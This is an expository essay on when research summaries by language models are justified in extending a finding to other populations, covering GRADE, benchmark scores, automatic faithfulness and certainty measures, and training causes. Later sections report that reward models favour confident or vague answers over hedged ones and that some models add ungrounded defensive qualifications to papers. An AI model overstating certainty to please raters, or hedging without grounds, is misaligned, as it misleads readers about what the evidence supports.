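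The user's question is the best place to find the target population. A parent who asks about a 15-year-old, for example, has named it. If no question names a population, the checker can try the ones a reader might plausibly have in mind. The sentence can stay generic if the verdict is the same for all of them, but otherwise it needs to name a population.

Generics about AI are especially hard to judge. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* says that research on large language models lacks coherent principles for when a finding about one model holds for a broader class. "LLMs overgeneralize research" is itself a generic about AI, and in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment it fitted LLaMA 3.3 far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

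### A drug trial and later patients

Casirivimab and imdevimab are antibodies that attach to the spike protein of the virus that causes covid-19. In randomized trials in 2020 and 2021, the combination reduced deaths among patients infected with the virus then in circulation, and the World Health Organization recommended it. A summary of those trials might read "casirivimab with imdevimab reduces deaths from covid-19".

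If the target is instead patients infected with omicron, a later variant, the drug and the outcome still match the trials, but the time and the variant don't. The variant matters most because the antibodies work by neutralizing the virus, and omicron has a different spike protein. In a selection diagram, a node would point to neutralization, which lies on the path from drug to survival. Adjusting for patients' ages would not correct for this difference.

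The sentence therefore depends on the assumption that the antibodies neutralize omicron about as well as they did earlier variants, but laboratory tests showed that they neutralize it much less well. As Guyatt and colleagues recount, the guideline panel had no trials in omicron patients, judged the old trials very indirect evidence, and recommended strongly against the antibodies. The sentence would have been a fair report for a patient in early 2021, but it is unjustified for omicron patients, and its wording doesn't show that it is out of date.

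Another example from Guyatt and colleagues shows a good transported claim. Patients who receive a mechanical heart valve, unlike those who receive a tissue valve, need long-term drugs to prevent clots. Reviewers wanted to know whether mechanical valves cause more bleeding in people on dialysis, but the direct evidence was very weak. They therefore used five randomized trials in other patients, in which the anti-clotting drug warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding compared with placebo (ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). They marked this evidence down for being indirect but still rated it as moderately certain.

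A summary could say that mechanical valves probably cause more bleeding in dialysis patients, and that this is inferred from trials of warfarin in other people. A reader who knows why warfarin might act differently in someone with kidney failure can then object to that inference.

### A benchmark score described as an ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for AI models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in Chinese on three kinds of medical question. The table gives the range of scores as a share of the available points.

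| Type of question | Number | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice on what a guideline recommends | 319 | 97.5% and 99.7% |
| Case with the clinical question stated | 852 | 29.2% and 65.8% |
| Real laboratory report, with the problem left for the model to find | 365 | 18.2% and 44.7% |

A summary that drew only on the first row might conclude that "AI models have mastered clinical guidelines". To test that sentence, the checker has to redefine the population as a set of tasks, the treatment as a particular model with its prompt and tools, and the time as the model's version. All three differ between the benchmark and the sentence.

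The most serious difference is in the tasks. The models could nearly always pick out a guideline's recommendation but did much worse when they had to apply one. Zhao and colleagues caution that the three parts also differ in format, scoring and the information supplied, so harder reasoning may not fully explain the drop. On the laboratory reports, for example, the model had to name a source to earn points for matching evidence to the patient. But the sentence claims mastery without any condition on format, so the drop is evidence against it whatever the cause.

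Prompts also affected the scores, which rose when Zhao and colleagues asked two of the models for detailed instead of concise answers. The detailed answers were about three to four times as long. Tools also make it harder to say which model is best. OpenEvidence, a medical system that the researchers used through its own website, came seventh on the stated cases and first on the laboratory reports. Across all ten models, the rankings on those two parts were only weakly related (correlation 0.19, confidence interval −0.51 to 0.73). *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews similar evidence that results for language models can fail to carry over to new prompts, tasks, model families and versions.

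Here is how the test would class four sentences based on the first row of the table.

| Sentence | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models each got at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice guideline questions right, in Chinese. | Reported | It matches the benchmark. |
| If these questions are typical, the models can recognize most guideline recommendations. | Transported | It states the assumption. |
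| AI models have mastered clinical guidelines. | Unlicensed | The same models did poorly at applying them. |
| AI models improve patients' care. | Unlicensed | The benchmark had no patient outcomes. |

Statisticians can examine the assumption in the second sentence. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) applies a formal measure of generalizability to a benchmark of 55 language models. It treats the subtasks as a random draw from a larger pool and calculates how many a study needs before its results are likely to hold in another draw. However, the pool consists of the subtasks in the original benchmark, so a high score would support a claim about more questions of the same kind, but not about a general ability.

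The last sentence needs a different kind of study. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Even this abstract's conclusion that the help "did not reduce treatment failure" is slightly too strong. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the odds of failure could have been as much as 45% lower with the AI. The abstract's next phrase, that any benefit is "probably modest", fits the data better.

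### GRADE and constraints on generality

GRADE calls the mismatches in step 2 "indirectness", meaning differences in population, intervention, comparison or outcome between the available studies and the question someone wants to answer. For each substantial difference, raters judge how likely it is to change the size of the effect. They then lower the certainty of the evidence by one level, occasionally two, or leave it unchanged.

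Raters can do this without a causal diagram or data on individual patients. GRADE also draws on experience of how often each kind of difference matters, which the formal theory lacks. Guyatt and colleagues consider a mismatch in population unlikely to justify a lower rating, because relative effects are usually similar across populations. They consider a mismatch in the intervention more likely to justify one, and a mismatch in the comparison more likely still, since a drug that beats a placebo may not beat the best existing treatment. A mismatch in outcomes is the greatest concern, because treatments that improve a laboratory measurement often fail to improve what patients care about.

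The 2024 review of medical journals counted claims that failed to mention a country, and the 2025 experiment mostly detected changes of tense. If Guyatt and colleagues' ranking is right, dropping "compared with placebo" or reporting lower blood sugar as better health is usually a worse mistake than omitting the country or changing the tense.

GRADE's default about populations is based on experience and can fail. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) examined how to apply published hazard ratios, a relative measure, for breast cancer drugs to the patients who actually receive them. It found no clear rule of thumb for how different the populations must be before the error becomes meaningful. GRADE also rates certainty without producing a new estimate, so someone who needs to know whether the benefit in the target population is 4 points or 8 needs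 the formal methods.

Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that papers include a statement of "constraints on generality" identifying the populations to which the authors expect a finding to apply. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends that each experiment on people using AI specify the users, tasks, organizational setting and AI system its findings are meant to cover, and what further evidence would justify extending the findings beyond these.

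Such a statement gives the target population, which the formal theory takes as given and a generic leaves out. It also comes from the people who know the study best, and a summarizer could copy it in a sentence without working out the limits itself. But authors can be wrong about how widely their results apply, and they have an interest in claiming that they apply widely, so the statement is better evidence of what the authors meant than of what is true.

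### Problems with the test

Few papers include a causal diagram, let alone one that shows how other populations might differ. Few of the medical articles in the 2024 review gave reasons for their broad claims, so a strict checker would judge most of those claims unjustified, including many that doctors would accept. The checker can supply the missing reason from general knowledge, but two checkers may then disagree.

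Statistical methods offer limited help. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) describes a way to look for a sufficient set of variables without knowing the diagram, but someone reading only a published paper doesn't have the data for that. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) acknowledges that even researchers with the data can never be certain they have measured everything that changes the effect. "Transported" can therefore only mean that the assumptions are stated and plausible.

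Many findings, such as a prevalence, a correlation or a benchmark score, are not causal effects. There is no treatment to impose, but comparing populations still works. Suppose a model gets 90% of recall questions and 30% of case questions right. It scores 78% on a test with 80% recall questions, but would score 36% in a clinic with only 10% recall questions, if its accuracy on each kind stayed the same. A claim that something is possible, such as that a model can solve a certain problem, needs only one sound example. The conditions are of little use for definitions, historical arguments or interviews, where a finding may not be a quantity.

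The hardest problem is that a summarizer that makes its own argument for applying a result elsewhere is also acting as a reviewer, and readers may credit that argument to the authors. When a user only asks for a summary of a paper, I think the model should stick to the reported claims and the extensions that the paper defends. When a user asks whether a treatment would work for a particular person, an answer limited to the trial participants is unhelpful, so the model should go further. It should first state what the study found and in whom, then separately explain why the result probably does or doesn't apply to that person.

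### Whether models can make these judgements

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model, given a study, a sentence from a summary and a named target population, can decide if the study justifies the sentence. Several recent experiments test parts of this task.

Du and colleagues tested ten models with questions about simulated data. One group of questions was about whether a causal effect holds across populations, periods or settings. In one of these questions, an educational programme has different effects in two populations. The models scored from 4% to 44% on this group when they worked from the raw data, and from 9% to 51% when they could write code to analyse it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest in both cases. Newer models have superseded all ten.

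The tasks also differ from judging a summary. The models had data on both populations and lost marks for omitting statistical details, so a low score doesn't show that a model would wrongly extend a result. The drop in scores as the researchers removed hints about what to look for is more relevant, because a summarizer normally gets no hints. Across all the causal questions, o4-mini's score without code fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest.

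The same paper shows that prior associations can override evidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged a drink beneficial when it was named HealthPlus and harmful when it was named UltraSugar, regardless of the data. A familiar drug name might similarly influence a judgement about scope.

Models can also be too strict. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) collected 96 conclusions from 16 sets of AI papers, and human reviewers labelled the support for each as moderate or weak. Under the labelling rule, limited scope alone is no reason to mark a conclusion down. If a claim stays within what a benchmark measured and the results support it, the lack of evidence from real use doesn't count against it. Three models that wrote and labelled conclusions directly were right 64% to 69% of the time, hardly better than always answering "moderate", which would be right 64% of the time.

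Fu and colleagues also built a system that listed each conclusion's gaps and limits, then graded it by an explicit policy. The system marked down 59 of the 61 conclusions with moderate support. Much of the problem came from offering extra labels. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", their average score on a 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.53 to 0.22. Part of that fall came from the scoring method, because the human labels had only two options and any other answer counted as wrong. Treating the extra labels as "weak" raised Claude's best result above its score with two options, but the other two models showed no such gain.

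The four-step test could fail in the same way, because a model that has just listed several differences may answer "unlicensed" too readily. A checker based on the test would need to include Fu and colleagues' rule, and its designers would have to count false alarms as well as missed errors.

Judging the strength of evidence is a separate skill, and smaller models are poor at it. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 downloadable models to grade the support for short clinical claims on a four-level scale, and their answers were no better than chance. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations did 25 to 27 percentage points better, though it relied largely on wording and did not transfer to new topics. The models saw each claim without the study behind it, so a summarizer with the full paper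 might do better.

Automated versions of GRADE have made more progress on the parts that depend on numbers. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of such tools, cites one with 97% accuracy for imprecision and 73% for risk of bias. A program can calculate imprecision from a study's own results, but indirectness depends on a question from outside the study. In *GRADE Meets AI*, Guyatt (2026) wrote that no AI tool for synthesizing evidence was yet trustworthy, affordable and easy enough to use for widespread adoption.

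A model might instead simulate the target population to fill the gap. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three models' simulated answers with those of 59,508 people in an experiment across 62 countries. The realism of the answers was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the treatment's effect. Choosing models and prompts for realism sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate, and two further multinational experiments showed the same pattern. A convincing simulation of older patients or of people in another country therefore does not justify extending a result to them.

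## Automatic measures of scope and certainty

People can apply the four-step test to only a few sentences at a time. Comparing models takes thousands of summaries, so researchers use programs to score them. Most of these programs are designed to catch invented facts or inflated confidence, and they often miss omitted limits on scope. Suppose a paper concludes that "dulaglutide lowers blood sugar more than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes", and a summary reads "dulaglutide lowers blood sugar more than placebo". The summary leaves out the population. Both sentences are generics, so the shorter one makes a broader claim, which could be false of other people even if the longer one is true.

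### Word overlap

The oldest measures count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, then combines its share of the summary with its share of the source. In the example, all seven words of the summary appear in order in the 13-word source, so the shares are 7/7 and 7/13, which combine to a score of 0.70. A faithful paraphrase, "in young people with type 2 diabetes, dulaglutide beats placebo at reducing glucose", has only five words in the same order as the source and scores 0.38.

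Overlap can still look like a good measure when comparing whole systems, even though it can't distinguish a summary that drops padding from one that drops the population studied. In *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), three models wrote plain-language summaries of 115 trial abstracts. Alpaca, an early open model, had by far the highest overlap with the abstracts (0.48, against 0.15 for GPT-4) and the best accuracy ratings. It mostly deleted text and copied the rest, which rarely introduces errors.

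*LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 automatic measures on seven collections of documents and found systematic failures among the word-overlap scores. A language model judged fluency well, but not accuracy on long documents. On a collection of long scientific papers, the model's accuracy scores correlated at −0.35 with human scores, so they tended to rank the summaries in the wrong order.

### Checking one fact at a time

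*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each against a trusted source. The score is the share of facts the source supports. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies checked against Wikipedia. About 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so marking whole sentences right or wrong would have been too crude.

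The dulaglutide summary states two facts: the drug lowers blood sugar, and it does so more than placebo. The source supports both, so the summary scores 100%. The summary omits the population studied, but this doesn't lower the score, which checks only what the summary states. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision, not recall, so it ignores what a text leaves out. The score also relies on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the sources don't conflict. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies, but research findings often violate all three.

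Splitting can also damage a claim that the summary got right. A sentence that correctly limits a result to youths may become "dulaglutide lowers blood sugar". *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) avoids this by keeping the core of a claim and attaching each limit to it as a separate qualifier. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" has a core and two qualifiers, which count as three units. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3, whereas a method that treats it as one claim would give it 0. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the scores correlated with human scores at about 0.9.

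TriQua also checks only what the summary contains, so it would give the dulaglutide summary 100%. The same structure could also be used to measure recall, or how much of the source the summary keeps. The source has a core and two qualifiers, the placebo and the youths. The summary keeps two of these three units, or 67%, and the comparison shows which one is missing. Liu and colleagues left recall out because having to choose which facts a text should have included makes the score more subjective. That is less of a problem when the reference is a single stated finding, though someone still has to decide which details limit it.

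### Entailment

An entailment model predicts whether one text guarantees another, contradicts it or does neither. In principle this is the right tool, because the dulaglutide source doesn't guarantee the summary, but these models can take shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tested for several, including a tendency to predict that a source guarantees any sentence that appears in it as an unbroken run of words. A model with this tendency would predict that "the nurse who treated the patient slept" guarantees "the patient slept". It would also accept the dulaglutide summary, which is the first seven words of its source. The shortcut often gives the right answer for reports of single events, but not for generics.

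Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, used an entailment model to measure how often the text a fact-checking system cited for a "supports" verdict entailed the whole claim. On one collection, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict on 67% of claims, but its cited text entailed the claim for only 30% of its "supports" verdicts. In a test against evidence that people had marked, the entailment check ranked a properly supported claim above an unsupported one 92% of the time.

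The researchers also tried splitting claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. This made the verdicts easier to inspect but lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 percentage points, because the parts lost their context. Checking the extracted passages against the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

Their system ignores any part that a claim doesn't mention. The dulaglutide summary doesn't mention patients, so the system would have no "who" to check. It also can't reliably handle cases where one passage supports a claim but a condition elsewhere undercuts it. This is a serious gap for research papers, which often state the age range only in the methods.

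Human raters can catch a missing population. In *FactPICO*, two senior medical students rated how accurately each summary gave the population, treatment, comparison and outcome, on a scale from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate). The dulaglutide summary would get 1 for population and 4 for the rest. Joseph and colleagues also tested nine automatic measures, some based on entailment or question answering and others on prompting a model. Their correlations with the population ratings ranged from about zero to 0.27. The best measure first extracted the key elements of the trial. Stronger models might match the human ratings more closely, but these results are a reason not to use a general faithfulness score as evidence about scope.

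### Certainty predictors

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, had people rate scientific findings by how certain they sounded, then trained a model to predict the ratings. The number of hedges in a sentence had a correlation of only 0.55 with its rating, and the model did somewhat better, at 0.63. Counting hedges misses sentences like "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which is plainly uncertain but contains no standard hedge. A hedge count like the one in *SciZoom* is therefore a limited measure of certainty.

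Such a model should give the dulaglutide source and summary nearly the same score, since neither has a hedge. Those scores would be correct, but they wouldn't reflect the population each text describes. Pei and Jurgens also labelled six aspects of certainty. One of them, "condition", is close to scope and covers results that depend on something, such as a cure that works only if a medicine can be made shelf-stable. It isn't clear that "in youths" would count as a condition, and the trained model was poor at recognizing uncertain conditions.

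Scoring each text separately can also understate increases in certainty, because the scores can bunch near the top of the scale. Belem and colleagues found this when they tested predictors of this kind on sentences whose certainty they had deliberately changed. If a source already scores near the maximum, a more certain summary has little room to score higher, while a less certain one can easily score lower. This could partly explain why Pei and Jurgens found news reports to be less certain than abstracts, when other studies have found a lot of inflation.

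Comparing the two texts directly avoids this problem. Belem and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini both texts without revealing which was the original and asked which stated the finding with more certainty. They asked again with the order reversed, counted contradictory answers as a tie, and reported increases and decreases in certainty separately. People find this judgement hard, and agreement among 129 annotators was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' average view, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator, so the model is a reasonable substitute for one person, but it is imprecise.

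A summary can also drop an uncertain statement, which a certainty score alone would not detect. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), which tests how models handle uncertain diagnoses, therefore uses one score for how much content a summary keeps and another for whether it preserves the uncertainty of that content. With a plain request for a summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 55% of the content and preserved the uncertainty in 43% of what it kept. A more careful prompt raised these figures to 68% and 63%. Nearly all the distortions turned a hedged diagnosis into a definite one.

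A model judge can also use a checklist. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, such as whether the summary omits hedges or turns a preliminary finding into an established fact. Four of the six cover only increases in certainty, so a summary that hedged everything would pass them.

### Exaggeration detectors

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, defined exaggeration as an increase in the strength of a causal claim. Their scale has four levels: no relationship (0), correlation (1), conditional causation (2) and causation (3). A press release exaggerates if its level is higher than the abstract's and downplays if its level is lower. The dulaglutide source and summary both score 3, because "lowers blood sugar" is a causal claim whether or not the sentence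 mentions youths, so the verdict is "same".

The researchers tested models on press releases and abstracts that Sumner's team and a later replication had labelled. They report macro-F1, which is also the main measure in *CalBrief*. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the model's uses of that label that were right with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the average over the labels, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. Models that compared the two sentences directly reached 0.47. Predicting each sentence's causal strength and then comparing the levels worked better, at 0.61, partly because the correct answers came from the same scale.

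Wührl and colleagues trained a model to detect changes in generality, the only detector here designed for the error in the dulaglutide summary. Its average macro-F1 was 0.47, while three small language models given written instructions scored only 0.22 to 0.33. Newer models would probably do better, but the human labels are also unreliable, since agreement on which of two findings was more general had a kappa of only 0.20. A low score against such labels could mean that the model is poor, the labels are poor, or both.

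### Overstatement scores for research papers

These measures all use the source text as the standard, so they can't detect exaggeration in the source itself. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims in machine-learning papers with the evidence in the same papers. The team collected 659 papers from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS, two major conferences, and used only papers that every reviewer had given the same overall score.

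Eight downloadable models labelled the data. They picked out, by majority vote, 10,641 sentences in abstracts and introductions that stated the authors' own contributions, then the passages, tables and figures that supported each claim. They also scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper's evidence alone and then with each peer review. The average of these scores is used as the correct answer for the test set.

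The reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. Most of the lowest scores went up and most of the highest went down, which James and colleagues interpret as calibration. But noisy scores would show the same pattern if the models scored the claims twice without reading any reviews, because an extreme first score is partly due to chance. The models also agreed with each other more after reading the reviews, though a shared review could make them agree even if the review was wrong.

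To check the automatic scores, two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge of the field each rated 30 claims. The agreement between human and automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. That is encouraging, but 30 claims are too few to show which kinds of overstatement the automatic labels miss. The paper doesn't report how well the two evaluators agreed with each other.

James and colleagues then trained models on two tasks, the first of which was to find the evidence for a claim in the paper. The best model's top 20 passages included 48% of the supporting passages, up from 41% before training. Claims in the test set had about 23 supporting passages each, so 20 could not cover them all. Still, a system that misses half the evidence may label a claim overstated only because it hasn't found the support.

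In the second task, models were given the labelled evidence and scored the overstatement. James and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that reaches 1 only if the scores match in value as well as order. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, went from 0.32 to 0.53 after training on text, and to 0.58 when it was also given figures and tables. The best models without this training, including GPT-5 mini, reached 0.49. Because the target was the average score from eight models, including a larger relative of Qwen3-VL-8B, these results mostly show how well one model can reproduce other models' scores.

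Removing the mention of youths from the dulaglutide claim should raise its *RIGOURATE* score, because the supporting evidence would cover only youths. One of the paper's examples suggests the rise might be small. The researchers reworded a claim about how a language model's internal representations move during training. A version that claimed to "formally prove" the effect scored 0.85. Another version scored only 0.2, although, according to the scoring model's explanation, it omitted the conditions under which the effect occurs. Across the dataset, claims with higher scores also contained more words like "guaranteed" and "fully". The score may therefore respond more to certainty than to scope. It also cannot record understatement, because 0 is the best score and a needlessly narrow claim can get it.

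### Narrow claims with good support

*CalBrief* is the main test of the opposite danger, marking down a claim just because it is narrow. Fu and colleagues labelled support for a conclusion as weak rather than moderate only if that support was partial, indirect or contested within the conclusion's scope. By the same logic, the dulaglutide claim about youths shouldn't lose marks just because the trial had no adults.

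Adding the labels "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" cut three models' average macro-F1 from 0.53 to 0.22, partly because every use of them counted as an error. Suppose a model labels all 61 moderate conclusions correctly, calls 5 of the 35 weak ones "weak" and calls the other 30 "insufficient evidence". It has separated the two groups perfectly, but its F1 is 1 for "moderate" and 0.25 for "weak", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.63. Counting "insufficient evidence" as "weak" would raise the macro-F1 to 1.

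The table shows the results after Fu and colleagues merged both extra labels into "weak". Each model had four runs with four labels, and the instructions and information differed between runs.

| Model | Two labels | Four labels, strict scoring | Four labels, best run after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.51 |

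Much of the fall therefore came from the scoring. The merged figures are somewhat inflated because they are each model's best of four runs. Merging also can't show whether the models were right to be uncertain, because the annotators had no option to express uncertainty.

Scores also depend on how the labels are merged. The researchers' own system, which applied fixed rules to the gaps and limits it had listed, scored 0.04 under strict scoring, 0.30 when "uncertain" was counted as weak, and 0.53 when it was counted as moderate. The system was still flawed, because it had downgraded nearly every moderate conclusion. Telling the three models about the gaps and limits made almost no difference to their scores, so the system's rules probably did more harm than the information did.

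With only 96 conclusions, these results are a pilot. Two people labelled the strength of the same 12 conclusions and agreed on all of them, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 22%.

### What a good test needs

A good test would label each element of scope separately as kept, widened or narrowed, because a single score can't show whether a summary left out the study population or the placebo comparison. Certainty needs its own label, since *RIGOURATE* and SmoothScore both combine it with scope. Raters should also judge one property at a time. Agreement was very low when Wührl and colleagues had annotators label everything together in pilot studies.

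The test should penalize both widening and needless narrowing, and report them separately so that they don't cancel out. If it penalized only widening, a model could do well by limiting every claim to the people in the study. The test also needs narrow, well-supported claims like those in *CalBrief*, to catch systems that mark them down. Narrowing can also make a claim wrong, since an average for all adults may not hold for older adults.

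The test should include some sources that already overstate their results. It would score each summary separately against the source's wording and against the study itself. A summary that repeats an exaggerated conclusion should pass the first check and fail the second.

The test should include pairs that differ in only one element, and paraphrases that keep the same meaning. A measure that depends on shared words would wrongly accept many of the pairs with one difference and reject many of the paraphrases.

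A test should report human agreement for each element separately. In *FactPICO*, agreement was 0.80 for the treatment, 0.73 for the comparison, 0.60 for the outcome and 0.56 for the population. An average would hide that agreement was lowest for the population, which is central to overgeneralization. Where raters often disagree, a test needs more of them and should record the spread of their answers.

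### Scoring one summary

The table compares this summary of the dulaglutide trial with the abstract's conclusion and with the trial itself: "Adding 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week to metformin may improve blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes." The table leaves out the setting, which the summary doesn't mention.

| Element | Change in the summary | Against the conclusion | Against the trial |
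|---|---|---|---|
| Population | "Youths", as in the conclusion; the trial enrolled ages 10 to 17 with a high BMI | Kept | Widened |
| Treatment | Only with metformin; the trial included patients with or without it | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Comparison | Placebo missing | Widened | Widened |
| Outcome | Blood sugar control | Kept | Kept |
| Time | 26 weeks missing | Widened | Widened |
| Certainty | "May improve" instead of "improved" | Lowered | Lowered |

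Compared with the conclusion, the summary keeps two of the five elements of scope, widens two and narrows one. Compared with the trial, it keeps one, widens three and narrows one. Its certainty is one step too low in both comparisons. If raters agreed as they did in *FactPICO*, which rated four of these elements, the verdict on population would be the least reliable of the four.

These percentages weight every element equally, a simplification FActScore also uses. Experience with GRADE suggests that omitting the placebo comparison is usually worse than describing the population too broadly, but nobody appears to have measured how much worse it is for readers of summaries.

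The older measures would rate the summary very differently. A fact-by-fact check would probably score it 100%, because the trial supports every claim in it. On Wright and Augenstein's scale, "may improve" is conditional causation and "improved" is causation, so their detector should classify the summary as downplaying the result, even though it omits both the placebo and the time limit.

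## Training models to keep a claim's limits

Developers could use scores like these to train models as well as to test them. Which training would help depends partly on why models drop a finding's limits. Researchers have proposed three main causes: overbroad claims in the text that models learn from, human raters who prefer confident answers, and pressure to be brief. The evidence is strongest for the raters' preference, but most of it concerns how certain a claim sounds rather than how broadly it applies.

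### Training text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models could learn to generalize at this stage, much as they pick up gender or racial bias. Research papers do contain many broad claims, but no study appears to have traced a widened claim in a summary back to the training text.

Thelwall used GPT-OSS 120B to look for hedges in the MDPI articles, and it found them in nearly every article in most fields. The exceptions were a journal on electronics and one on fractals, where mathematical results may not need hedging. Training text could still be a cause of lost scope despite these hedges, because a sentence can contain both a hedge and a generic.

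There is some evidence against this explanation for overconfidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted "strengtheners", which make a claim sound more certain, and "weakeners", which make it sound less certain. Models trained on human feedback used more strengtheners than weakeners, while versions without that training used more weakeners. If the original text were the main source of overconfidence, those versions should have shown it too.

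### Raters and reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

`P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))`

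where r1 and r2 are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

*Relying on the Unreliable* found an average score of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with strengtheners and −1.86 for statements with weakeners. If those scores follow the usual formula, the gap between the plain and weakened averages corresponds to a preference of more than 99% for the plain statements. Human raters' choices were less lopsided. They tended to reject answers with weakeners, but strengtheners were also slightly more common in the answers they rejected than in those they chose. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, also from 2024, found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that ended with a high confidence rating.

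The raters in these data disliked hedges but did not prefer emphatic language, so Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestion that raters favour confident answers is only partly right. LLaMA 3.3's sentence about dulaglutide is a plain statement, the type with the highest average reward.

More recent reward models also favor confident answers over hedged ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model in a standard ranking at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, when a good reward model should do the reverse. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

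Fein and colleagues partly corrected this bias without retraining, reducing it in all five reward models. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activations for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, then removed that component before the model calculated its score. The models then favoured the direct version where they had originally ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version where they had ranked them wrongly. However, a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the speaker's own doubt, and nobody has shown that the correction would preserve a "may" that came from a paper.

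In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on scope. They took answers to 100 questions, mostly written by people and about language-processing research, and made a vaguer version of each answer. For example, they contrast "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" with a list of loose claims such as "supports health". Four reward models rated the vague version higher more often than people preferred it, and their ratings went against the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

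Bharadwaj and colleagues also studied length, lists, jargon and flattery. Across all five features, the correlation between a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Some of the problem may therefore come from reward models exaggerating small patterns in human choices. But a vague answer isn't quite the same as one that omits a dose, and neither team trained a summarizer to see whether its claims became broader.

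As further evidence, Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, generalized less than most of the other new models, as they would expect of a model tuned less on user feedback. This is weak evidence, because we can't tell how much feedback training a model has had from its release as a preview.

### Brevity

Some reward models penalize length. Fein and colleagues had a model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the padded solutions, but several newer ones chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Developers had trained the newer ones to avoid rewarding length and apparently overcorrected. A summarizer trained with such a reward could learn to cut a limit such as "over 26 weeks" to save words, but this is conjecture.

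Brevity can't fully explain why models drop a claim's limits. In *Possible or Definite?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more hedges when it rewrote clinical notes in plain language than when it summarized them, although only the summaries had to be concise. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* also had to be brief, but they mostly kept the scope of the articles. A direct test would be to have one model summarize the same paper at several lengths and count the limits that remain in each summary.

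### When evaluators reward caution

Evaluators can also push models to qualify claims too much. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked each of 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs to hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The researchers then counted "ungrounded" qualifications, which had no support in the material the model had received.

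In paragraphs that analysed results, the original text had 0.04 qualifications per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5's versions had 0.08, and GPT-6 Astra's had 1.30. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%. When the researchers asked only for polishing, the models' versions had no more qualifications than the originals.

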